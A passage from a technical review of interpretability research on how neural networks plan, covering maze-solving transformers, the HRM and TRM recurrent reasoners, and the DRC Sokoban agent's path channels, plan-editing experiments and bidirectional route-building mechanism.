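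Spies and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested whether such models use their map. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In models trained on mazes of up to 7 × 7 squares, they isolated features that represent individual connections, and interventions showed that the models rely on them. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the models could also handle more of these features at once than had occurred in training. These studies show how the models represent the maze, but they do not explain step by step how a model gets from the map to a route. Brinkmann and colleagues give such an explanation for trees.

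### Recurrent reasoning models

Two networks solve much harder mazes. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, which repeatedly updates two internal states, one fast and one slow, and reads its answer from the slow one. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two networks with one small network that alternately revises an internal state and its answer. Both learned from 1,000 solved mazes in the Maze-Hard benchmark, where the grid is 30 × 30 and the shortest route is longer than 110 steps.

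HRM, with 27 million parameters, solved 74.5% of the test mazes, and TRM, with 7 million, solved 85.3%. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same examples, solved none.

These scores understate what TRM can do. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Maze-Hard maze can have between $10^4$ and $10^{10}$ equally short routes. The maze's label shows only one of them. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) attributes the choice to the tie-breaking rule of the program that generated the labels. Training also uses flipped and rotated copies of each maze, and a flipped label may not show the route the rule would pick in the flipped maze. With those labels corrected, TRM reached 94.5%. On mazes with a single shortest route, three TRM models scored between 99.8% and 100% in *Input-Conditioned Search for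 Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026).

Nobody has yet identified the procedure behind these scores. Wang and colleagues looked at pictures of HRM's intermediate answers and say that it appears to explore several routes at once, drop the blocked or inefficient ones and then refine what is left, but they leave a definitive answer to later work. Ren and Liu found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) that when HRM solves a maze, it nearly always does so in the first few of its 16 passes. Miyanishi and Morimura likewise saw the sharpest change at the first step in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026). So if HRM does explore and prune routes, it must do most of this very early.

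*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find the mechanism. Replacing HRM's fast state from the fifth pass onward with one from another maze lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, so this state carries much of the route while HRM is working. Finding the relevant parts of the state was harder. A probe on the slow state predicted with 95.7% accuracy whether the network's route validly joined start and goal, but erasing the direction the probe had found did no more damage than erasing a random one. Removing the 50 most active sparse autoencoder features lowered performance by 2.99 points, compared with 3.35 points for 50 random features. HRM's state contains the route, but the information is spread too widely for these tools to show how HRM builds it.

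### A goal given in the input

For all these networks, the intended goal is almost certain, because the input marks the endpoints and the training labels give the correct output for them. Bansal and colleagues also changed the goal partway through a run. After 50 iterations, when their network had solved a maze, they moved the end two steps closer to the start, and the output showed the new route within a few more iterations.

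This certainty provides ground truth, but it leaves little for a goal detector to find. A detector could correctly report that the network connects the two marked squares, but a person could learn that from a few training examples. The remaining uncertainty is about details such as loops and tie-breaking, which are closer to quirks of the procedure than to a rival goal. The cheese network has the opposite drawback, because its goal is still disputed. FAR.AI moved on from dead-end filling to Sokoban, where a network has to build routes for several boxes.

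## What shows that the Sokoban network plans?

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The levels used in this research have four boxes, four target squares and an 8 × 8 playing area with walls around and inside it. At each step the player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, but if a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The player wins by getting every box onto a target.

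Because the player can't pull boxes, a wrong push can be fatal. A box in a corner stays there, since the player has nowhere to stand to push it out. Some fatal pushes even look like progress. In this small level, P is the player, B a box, T a target and # a wall:

```
#########
#  ######
#  ######
#PBT BT##
#  ######
#########
```

A player that looks only for the quickest reward loses this level on its first move. It pushes right, which puts the first box on a target at once but also plugs the corridor, so it can no longer reach the second box properly. The solution is to push the first box up from below, walk into the corridor, push the second box onto the far target, then come back and push the first box down into place.

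FAR.AI described its Sokoban agent in several papers with overlapping authors. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, give the reward: −0.1 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. A 30-step solution that never pushes a box off a target therefore earns

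$$4 \times 1 + 10 - 30 \times 0.1 = 11.$$

### The DRC architecture

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means they gave the network neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure, and trained it on reward alone.

DRC stands for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a network with a memory, and it learns rules for what to keep, overwrite and pass on at each step. In a ConvLSTM the memory is a stack of grids, and small filters update each square from its neighbours. DRC(3,3) has three such layers, each with 32 channels aligned with the board, and runs all three layers three times before every move. If $i_t$ is the encoded board at time $t$, $s_{t-1}$ the memory left over from the previous move and $f$ one run through the three layers, the new memory is

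$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

Each run is called a tick. After the third tick, a small ordinary network turns the last layer's output into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

Two features of this design make planning possible, although planning is not built in. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can continue a computation it began at an earlier move. The channels also keep the layout of the board, which gives the network a natural place to store facts about particular squares. A filter reaches only one square outward per layer, so detailed information takes time to cross the board, although the network also shares each channel's average and maximum with every square.

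### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They preferred to test whether a network could cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make use of extra time, as planning should allow.

DRC(3,3) did well on all of these. It solved 99% of unseen levels from the standard set, while an earlier agent with a built-in simulator solved 84%. With only 10,000 training levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller DRC network. Its performance also dropped only slightly when the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven. These results are consistent with planning, but also with very good pattern recognition.

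In a more specific test, the researchers gave the network extra time to compute by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. These thinking steps raised the network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. An LSTM without the grid layout didn't improve, so extra time doesn't help every network with a memory. The medium set may favour this effect, because it consists of levels that a small DRC network failed ten times when the researchers reset its memory after every move. Continuing a computation from move to move is probably especially useful on such levels.

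FAR.AI's replication found that thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points, but its papers give different numbers of steps for this gain. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested 50,000 medium levels and report that the solve rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to a peak of 81.3% with six. Taufeeque and colleagues write in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the gain comes from showing the network the first board ten times. Six is better supported, because with six steps the network newly solved 6.87% of all levels and newly failed 2.23%, a net gain of 4.64 points. The figure of ten may come from the original experiment, where it was the maximum number of steps.

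In the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it took longer to place the first three boxes and less time to place the fourth. In one example, the agent without thinking steps began by pushing a convenient box one square to the right, which later made it impossible to get another box to its target. With thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that solved the level. Levels with longer optimal solutions also tended to need more thinking steps. In about 5% of levels, the agent given extra time still succeeded but earned less reward.

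Bush and colleagues ran a sharper version of this test on levels similar to the small one above, with corridors of different lengths. The network has to account for a box at the far end of the corridor to avoid blocking the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two at length 10 and three at length 14. This increase would have no obvious explanation if extra time only improved the network's general evaluation of the board. Information may take longer to travel down a longer corridor, but here that information concerns a later consequence of the first push.

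### Pacing

FAR.AI's agent also takes extra time without being forced to. It has no do-nothing move, but it sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, which the researchers call pacing. A six-step loop incurs 0.6 in penalties and delays every later reward, which training discounts by 3% per step.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when a bad push can do the most damage. If pacing gives the network time to plan, its plans should be poor when a cycle starts and improve quickly during the cycle. The group measured this with a probe that reads the planned direction of each box, comparing steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. The results on hard levels were as follows.

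| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Improvement in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

This comparison is suggestive but not decisive. The researchers matched the two groups by time step, not by plan quality, and a poor plan has more room to improve. Some of the cycles may also be accidental.

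The interventions are more convincing. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, researchers made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 steps were exactly those it would have taken after the cycle. Thirty steps is the median length of a solution in the standard training set. The walking apparently did little except give the network more time to compute.

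The group then trained new agents that had a do-nothing move. The penalty per step was 0.1 for moving and 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 for doing nothing, depending on the agent. Agents with a smaller penalty for doing nothing waited more and walked in loops less. The total number of steps spent waiting or looping stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. An agent that looped because it was lost would have been less likely to switch to waiting. The new agents trained for 800 million steps and solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

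The network doesn't seem to represent clearly that it is pacing. A probe trained to tell whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The group calls the pacing "purposeful", but training could have favoured loops in positions where the plan was still weak without producing anything like a decision to stop and think.

### Reading the plan

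To find out what the network computes during this time, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent will next enter it and which way the next box to leave it will go. Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never. The researchers took the correct answers from the rest of the episode, after the agent had played it.

A probe for one square reads only that square's 32 memory values, using a separate set of weights for each possible answer. In the second layer, these probes reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions of box pushes. The same kind of probe on the raw board scored zero for three of the directions, but this baseline is easy to beat because one square of the board contains so little information. When both kinds of probe could read a 3 × 3 patch, those on the raw board scored only 0.40 to 0.42, while those on the network's memory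 scored 0.93 to 0.94.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually join up into routes from boxes to targets, and in many levels they give a full solution within the first few steps. FAR.AI's probe for box directions could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network stores a list of future actions as well as a map of arrows. They trained much larger probes to predict what the agent would do one to ten steps later, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The map still meets Taufeeque and colleagues' predictive condition for a plan, which allows the reader to know the situation in which each action occurs. If a box will be on a given square, the arrow there gives the next push. But the arrows for boxes don't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes or how it will walk between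 them. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and trained other probes for the next box and the agent's route.

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the network to evaluate its plans. They made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels and read the plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plan steadily became a better prediction of what the agent went on to do. This shows that the network refines its plan, but it could make a plan more complete without comparing good and bad routes.

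The examples of changed plans come closer to showing that the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the first plan sends a box down a short corridor, where it would block another box's path, and a few ticks later the arrows show a longer route that avoids the problem. In other levels, the researchers added a wall across the planned route after the first step, and the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed to use the shortcut in three of the five levels shown but not in the other two. These are selected examples in handmade levels, so they show that the network can revise a bad plan but not how often it does.

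### Editing the plan

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for a chosen answer to the memory at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short option. To change this, the researchers marked the squares of the short route as "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

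| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box edits in the last layer are the clearest result, because random edits there almost never worked. Random edits to the agent's route succeeded more often, and their success rate varied widely between sets of random weights (a standard deviation of about 38 points in the last layer). With only two paths available, almost any disturbance that puts the agent off the short one may be enough for an edit to succeed.

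Most of the edit closes the short route, which raises a similar worry about the trained probes. When the researchers left out the "never" marks and kept only the arrow, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's, so the agent's path seems to depend heavily on which squares the network has ruled out. But the arrow covered only the beginning of the long route, and the network had to supply the rest.

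In a further experiment, Bush and colleagues collected 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking steps. They edited a single square, either to indicate that the agent would step into the corridor or to send the nearby box out of the way. With a suitable choice of layer and strength, these edits let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. This result is harder to explain as mere disturbance, because a random disturbance is much less likely to produce a good solution than to spoil one.

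### Why FAR.AI's success rates are lower

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested their edits on about 24,000 positions in hard benchmark levels. In the best case, where an edit only has to work for one of the alternative moves, the success rate was 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for the agent's direction. Averaged over all alternatives, the rate for box directions fell to 49.3%.

The two groups measured different things. Bush and colleagues chose levels with a good alternative route, repeated the edit at every step and checked the outcome of the whole level. FAR.AI tried to change one move at a time in ordinary hard levels, where many alternative moves don't help solve the level. A network that revises its plan might well resist some of these edits. In a nearly empty level, FAR.AI's agent followed an edited box route while the researchers maintained the edit for four steps, then switched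 to a shorter route when they stopped.

The pattern is also reversed, since Bush and colleagues had more success with the agent's route and FAR.AI had more with the boxes. The test levels help explain this. Bush and colleagues' agent-route levels are mainly about where to walk, whereas in hard levels the pushes usually decide where the agent has to go. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that their agent's stored route matters only while it isn't pushing a box, and their test did not filter for those moments. In a handmade level with two equally good walking paths, edits to the agent's direction worked on FAR.AI's network too. Directly editing the channels that carry the plan, instead of using a probe, raised the best-case score for boxes slightly, to 86.3%.

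The groups also trained separate agents. Both used DRC(3,3), but the training differed:

| | Bush and colleagues' agent | FAR.AI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Symbols for what is on each square | Colour picture, one pixel per square |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2 billion |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Do-nothing move | Yes | No |
| Unseen standard levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

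The success rates therefore can't be treated as two measurements of the same network. Despite these differences, both agents contain readable plans that affect their moves, which is more reassuring. Garriga-Alonso is an author of both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

### When the plans appear in training

Both groups found that the benefit of thinking time appears early. In FAR.AI's agent it was already strong after 70 million of the 2 billion training steps. It then kept growing for a while on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the added thinking steps helped less on medium levels because the network was getting better at them and also learning when to pace.

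Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The copies whose plans the probes could read better also gained more from the thinking steps. The agent became able to improve its plan during thinking steps over the same period.

We would expect this if the network uses the extra time to work on its plans. On its own it would be weak evidence, because many things a network learns early in training improve together. The editing experiments provide the causal evidence that this comparison lacks.

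The results extend to other sizes of DRC. FAR.AI's DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, also paces and improves its plans with time, though a probe trained on it is worse at predicting distant pushes. Bush and colleagues found plans they could read and edit in DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1). DRC(9,1) matters most for how general the finding is, because it runs its layers only once per move, like an ordinary recurrent network.

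### Does a network without memory plan too?

The ResNet is a harder case. It is a deep convolutional network with no memory between moves, so it has to compute each move from the current board alone. It can't pace to gain time or benefit from thinking steps. It still plays Sokoban well. FAR.AI's version solved 97.9% of standard test levels and 26.2% of hard levels, compared with 99.3% and 42.8% for DRC(3,3).

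FAR.AI's appendix reports that a probe reading all layers of its ResNet predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, about as well as the probe on DRC(3,3). The ResNet probe could predict pushes 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. Among probes on single layers, those on early to middle layers did best, scoring up to 63.9%. The plan did not improve over successive moves, as expected for a network that starts again at each move. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that the ResNet represents a plan and builds it up through its layers, but that their findings about refinement over time and pacing don't apply to it. The paper's introduction calls the ResNet's plan causal, but the appendix gives only prediction scores, not interventions.

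Bush and colleagues did intervene, on a different ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's route up to about the sixteenth. In pictures of four levels, arrows showing the probes' predictions formed a workable solution by the tenth block in two levels but not in the other two. Some arrows changed in ways that look like the network correcting a bad plan. Edits in the first block succeeded very often, for both walking paths and box routes. The researchers call this preliminary evidence of planning.

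The success in the first block is odd because the probes were less accurate there than later on. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan at once and then refines it, which would make the first version the easiest to change. An early edit might instead change the description of the board that later layers receive, much as adding a wall would. The agent would then take the long route even if the edited values were not yet part of a plan. Repeating FAR.AI's single-move test at every block would help distinguish these explanations.

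The groups agree that a ResNet can contain readable information about distant pushes. It is still unclear whether the ResNet evaluates plans or mostly recognizes good routes in a single pass, and its performance doesn't settle the question. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared networks at different stages of training, ResNets and DRC(3,3) networks that did equally well on standard levels also did about equally well on harder ones. If memory gave DRC(3,3) a kind of planning that the ResNet lacked altogether, one might expect DRC(3,3) to do better on the harder levels.

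## How does the Sokoban network build and choose a plan?

Probes can read the Sokoban network's plan, but they don't show how the network made it. In *Interpreting learned search* (another version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out a large part of the procedure by examining the weights of FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) agent. The network starts short stretches of route at the boxes and the target squares, and lengthens them from both ends. It erases stretches that run into obstacles. Where a box could still go more than one way, the directions suppress one another until one is left.

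### Path channels

The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state and sorted them by what makes each one active.

| What the channel marks | Channels |
|---|---|
| The direction in which a box will leave a square | 20 |
| The direction in which the agent will leave a square | 10 |
| Several of these directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move, at the agent's own square | 4 |
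| The agent's next move, copied across the whole grid | 4 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three rows make up the 59 path channels. If a box-right channel is active at some square, the agent will push the box on that square to the right. A route is a trail of neighbouring squares, each of which points to the next. (Some channels mark a direction with a strongly negative number instead of a positive one. For simplicity, "positive" below means "marks the direction" for every channel.)

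A single map of this kind would fail when two boxes cross the same square in different directions. The network avoids this by using separate channels for the short term (roughly the next ten moves) and the long term (about ten to fifty moves away). If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downward, a short-term channel stores "right" while a long-term channel stores "down". After the first box has passed, "down" moves into a short-term channel.

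To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from five facts about the current board and twelve about future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66.4% with the real activations, compared with 20.8% when they used the current board alone, so these channels carry information about the future. The correlation was lower for the agent channels, at 50.8%, not far above the 40.2% for channels without a label. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no facts about future moves can't capture a plan that is still forming or a route that the network later rejects.

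### How the hidden state changes

At every tick, each layer computes four grids of numbers for each of its channels, called gates and written $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$. The values of $i$ and $o$ lie between −1 and 1, and those of $j$ and $f$ between 0 and 1. The gates update a memory cell $c$ and the hidden state $h$:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f\,c_{\text{old}} + i\,j, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o\,\tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

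Each multiplication works square by square. The researchers tested which parts matter by replacing them with their average values at the first tick of every move. Doing this to the old memory cell lowered performance by 21.3%, and doing it to $f$ lowered it by 2.7%. Doing it to $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ left the network unable to solve any level. They therefore replaced the carried-over part of the cell with a constant $\mu$:

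$$h_{\text{new}} \approx o\,\tanh(\mu + i\,j)$$

The loss of 21.3% shows that the simplified equation leaves something out. It doesn't remove the network's memory, though, because every gate also depends on earlier hidden states. The output gate, for example, is

$$o = \tanh(W_e * e + W_1 * h_{\text{below}} + W_2 * h_{\text{old}} + b)$$

where $e$ is the encoded picture of the board, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the hidden state of the layer below, $h_{\text{old}}$ is the layer's own hidden state one tick earlier and $b$ is a constant. The lowest layer has none below it, so it receives the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick. The symbol $*$ means sliding a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the board. Most of the planning procedure is in the kernels $W_1$ and $W_2$, which connect path channels to one another.

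### Starting and lengthening a route

The encoder, which first processes the picture, contains only linear operations, so the researchers could merge its weights with those of the gates into single 9 × 9 kernels that map the picture directly to a channel. Kernels for a box-right channel respond to a box a few squares to the left or to a target a few squares to the right. They therefore start one stretch of route leading away from the box and another leading into the target. Kernels for the other directions work the same way.

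Plan extension kernels then lengthen both stretches. A box that leaves square $x$ to the right arrives at the next square and may continue right from there. It may also have reached $x$ from the square on the left. One kernel copies "right" forward from $x$ to the next square, and another copies it backward to the previous one. Turn kernels connect channels for different directions, so that a stretch going right can continue downward. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so the network mostly turns a route only when it can't extend it straight ahead.

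The extension stops at a target or a box. The straight kernels would otherwise continue it into the occupied square and beyond, but the encoder and the channels that mark targets cancel this by adding negative values there.

Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, meaning a component that encodes how actions change the situation. The term fits if "situation" means the position of one box. Unlike an ordinary Sokoban solver, the kernels do not compute what the whole board would look like after a push.

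A 3 × 3 kernel can carry information only one square at a time, but the network has several channels for each direction, spread over three layers, and can extend a route by more than one square per tick by passing it from layer to layer. On a 20 × 20 board, routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

The pattern of forward and backward kernels is an average over many channels. The researchers displayed the individual kernels that link one box-down channel to another, and most did not show the ideal pattern, though many did. The procedure therefore describes the combined effect of these kernels better than it describes any single kernel.

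### Erasing a failed route

The same kernels also let the network backtrack. Suppose a backward kernel has a positive weight $w$ and the activation at some square on the route is $a$. The kernel adds $w \cdot a$ to the gate at the previous square. If $a$ is positive, this extends the route backward. If the route has run into a wall and $a$ is negative, it weakens the activation at the previous square. Over several ticks, this erases the last part of the route, so a different direction can replace it. The forward kernels can similarly carry a negative value from the start of a route toward its end.

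The slides by Taufeeque and colleagues show a route with three straight segments, the last of which runs into a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall through a long-term box-right channel. When the researchers removed these values, the agent ignored the wall.

They also tested this mechanism more widely by flipping negative activations to positive on squares next to a planned route. If the negative value had been erasing the route, the neighbouring square on the route should no longer weaken. This worked in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels.

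The result for long-term channels is good evidence for the erasing mechanism, but for short-term channels the prediction failed about as often as it succeeded. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that short-term channels also contain negative values for other reasons, such as competition between directions and rules of thumb for avoiding positions where a box gets stuck. They expect the figure to improve if those cases are left out, but they do not report testing this. So far, the mechanism has firm support only for moves that are still some way off.

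### Competition between directions

If extension and erasing leave a box with two usable routes, the network has to choose one. At each square, the short-term channels for a given direction strengthen themselves and weaken those for the other directions. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. It doesn't involve the long-term channels, so a plan for a later box can survive while the network chooses what to do first.

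A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a small lead can decide which direction wins. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and each update subtracts half of the other direction's value from each. After one update the values are 0.28 and 0.22, after two they are 0.17 and 0.08, and after three "right" is just below zero while "down" is still at 0.13. In the network, the extension kernels also add to each direction's value from its neighbours along the route, so the winner's value need not shrink as it does here.

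The researchers show the mechanism at work on a board with two equally good routes for one box. The sketch below has the same arrangement, with box B, target T and arrows for the two routes:

```
B  →  →  ↓
↓        ↓
↓        ↓
→  →  →  T
```

Each move consists of three ticks, and the routes develop as follows.

- **First move, second tick.** Both routes are already visible, because the encoder has started stretches at the box and at the target. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong.
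- **The next few ticks.** Straight kernels lengthen the stretches along the sides, and turn kernels connect them at the corners. Negative values at the target stop the routes from running past it.
- **Second move, third tick.** "Down" wins on the box's square. This is the sixth tick, so the signals have passed through 18 layers in all.
- **Third move, second tick.** The last extension of the plan is complete.

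The network breaks the tie in favor of "down" because the "down" channels strengthen themselves slightly more than the "right" channels, not because the lower route is better. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, the network could no longer suppress the second route, and both routes stayed active.

The agent makes its first move before this competition has ended, so it may act on an unsettled plan on a board where the first push matters. This helps explain why thinking steps at the start of a level prevent some fatal mistakes. The agent's own path can also remain unsettled for longer. On a handmade level with two equally good ways to walk to a box, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) saw the agent take three steps right, return to its starting point and then go left.

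### From the plan to a move

The box channels contain routes for the boxes, but the network must output a move for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so one of the agent-down channels copies the pattern of a box-down channel, shifted up by one square. Agent channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent's position to the square from which it will push.

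Eight more channels output the plan's next move. Four of them, one for each direction, pick out the move at the agent's square. The other four spread it across the whole grid, where the final part of the network reads it.

### Tests of the account

Most of the evidence so far comes from the weights and from selected boards. Taufeeque and colleagues also used ordinary medium-difficulty levels to test whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. They ran the network on the previous picture with an empty memory, then used the result to replace the contents of a chosen group of channels. This removes what the channels had accumulated over earlier moves but keeps what the network can compute from one picture.

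| Channels cleared | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because they involve equal numbers of channels. Clearing path channels did about four times as much damage, so most of the memory that matters is in the channels the researchers had identified. The remaining 10.5% is too large to ignore, and some of it may come from the unlabeled channels.

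The researchers also repeated the earlier single-move editing test on each group of channels, at 10,000 points in benchmark levels, with these best-case scores.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
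| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the agent | 20.7% |

The two highest scores provide little evidence about planning because those channels lie just before the output, so changing them is close to changing the move directly. The scores for the box and agent channels are more informative, and both are higher than the scores for the corresponding probes.

#### Larger boards

The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its final layers can't accept any other size. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small probe that reads the next move from the last recurrent layer. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions, but it failed on some simple ones. In one design, the agent has to push boxes through zigzagging lanes. The network solved this level up to 15 × 15 and failed at every larger size,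 however many thinking steps it had.

The path channels showed the reason. The activation along a route weakens as the route gets longer, and the plan fades beyond 10 to 15 squares. This rarely matters on a small board, so training did not correct it. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state, $W_1$ and $W_2$ in the equation above, by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of a level that requires backtracking. Before the change, it had solved that level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

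Larger multipliers can disrupt planning. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40 × 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere on the board changed erratically. This is roughly what one would expect if negative signals could no longer erase a strong but mistaken route.

The repair is impressive because it was based on a diagnosis of why the network failed. But it is a blunt change that would help almost any procedure that passes signals across a board, so it is better evidence that the signals fade than that the details of the algorithm are right. Multiplying only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well, which suggests that other channels also help sustain a long route.

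#### Other training runs

One network's algorithm could be an accident of its random starting weights, so the researchers trained DRC(3,3) four more times. They labelled the new networks' channels automatically, by how well each channel predicts future moves. On the original network, this method reproduced the hand labels for box and agent channels only moderately well, with an F1 of 73.7%.

All four new networks had short-term and long-term path channels and similar kernels for straight extension. Each had between 21 and 28 box channels, while the same method found 31 in the original. Most also had the competition between directions. These similarities show that training regularly produces the same components. However, the comparison covers only labels and weights, not the interventions that link those components to behaviour in the original network.

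#### When the competition appears in training

The researchers also followed the weights between short-term box channels over the course of training. They compared the average weight from a direction to itself, $s$, with the average weight from one direction to another, $r$:

$$\text{WTA}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - r}{|s| + |r|}$$

The measure stayed near −1 for the first 10 million steps, then rose quickly and reached +1 at 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The formula gives exactly +1 whenever $s$ is positive and $r$ is negative, even if both are tiny, so this score shows that directions strengthen themselves and weaken each other, but not how strongly. The weights kept growing in magnitude, to about 0.5 for $s$ and −0.2 for $r$. The pattern was thus in place well before 70 million steps, by which point FAR.AI found that thinking steps already helped a great deal.

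### Does the network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively reported that the agent did not search. They had looked for several plans present at the same time and for a mechanism for choosing between them, and found neither.

Their main attempt used a probe to read the network's own estimate of future reward from each square. It explained between 41.0% and 79.2% of the variation in that estimate, depending on the layer. But when the researchers looked at its output on the board, they saw no sign that it gave separate values for different plans. A probe with access to the whole board explained nearly all the variation, probably because it could count the squares the agent was going to step on.

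They also compared the agent with A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising-looking positions first. If the agent searched in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A\* had to examine more positions, but the correlation was weak.

Neither result is strong evidence against search. The amount of searching A\* does depends on the rule it uses to judge positions, which in this case added up the distances from each box to its nearest target. A network that builds routes from both ends, and for several boxes at once, could be searching even if different levels are hard for it. The probe tested for an estimate of reward, but the later work indicates that the network chooses between routes by the strength of their activations, which need not match such an estimate. One version of the 2024 paper even took the agent's behaviour as strong evidence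 of search, while allowing that the agent might instead use elaborate rules of thumb.

Bush and colleagues reached a more positive view by watching plans develop in their own DRC(3,3) agent. In some levels the arrows grew forward from a box, in others backward from a target, and often several routes grew at once. The agent also formed plans when the researchers removed its character from the board, which is consistent with a procedure that starts from boxes and targets. They compared this process to an evaluative search from both ends, but they based the comparison on selected examples like these, which can't show what causes a route to grow.

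The extension kernels show what those pictures could not: that FAR.AI's agent builds routes from both ends, and why. On the board with two equal routes, both candidates exist at the same time and an identifiable set of weights selects between them, which answers both of the 2024 complaints. The 2024 finding of no explicit search is therefore out of date in its original form.

The network meets part of the group's strict standard for search, since it generates several routes and selects one. Whether it also evaluates their outcomes depends on what counts as evaluation. A route that leads into a wall loses strength because of where it leads, which is a reasonable, if crude, case of judging a plan by its consequences. But when two routes both reach the target, the choice may depend on which one connected first or on a slight imbalance between "down" and "right".

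The group's own descriptions vary too. Taufeeque and colleagues used "learned search" in the title of one version of their paper, but "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" in the abstract they presented at ICLR in 2026. In their slides, they wrote that the network has "sort of a value function".

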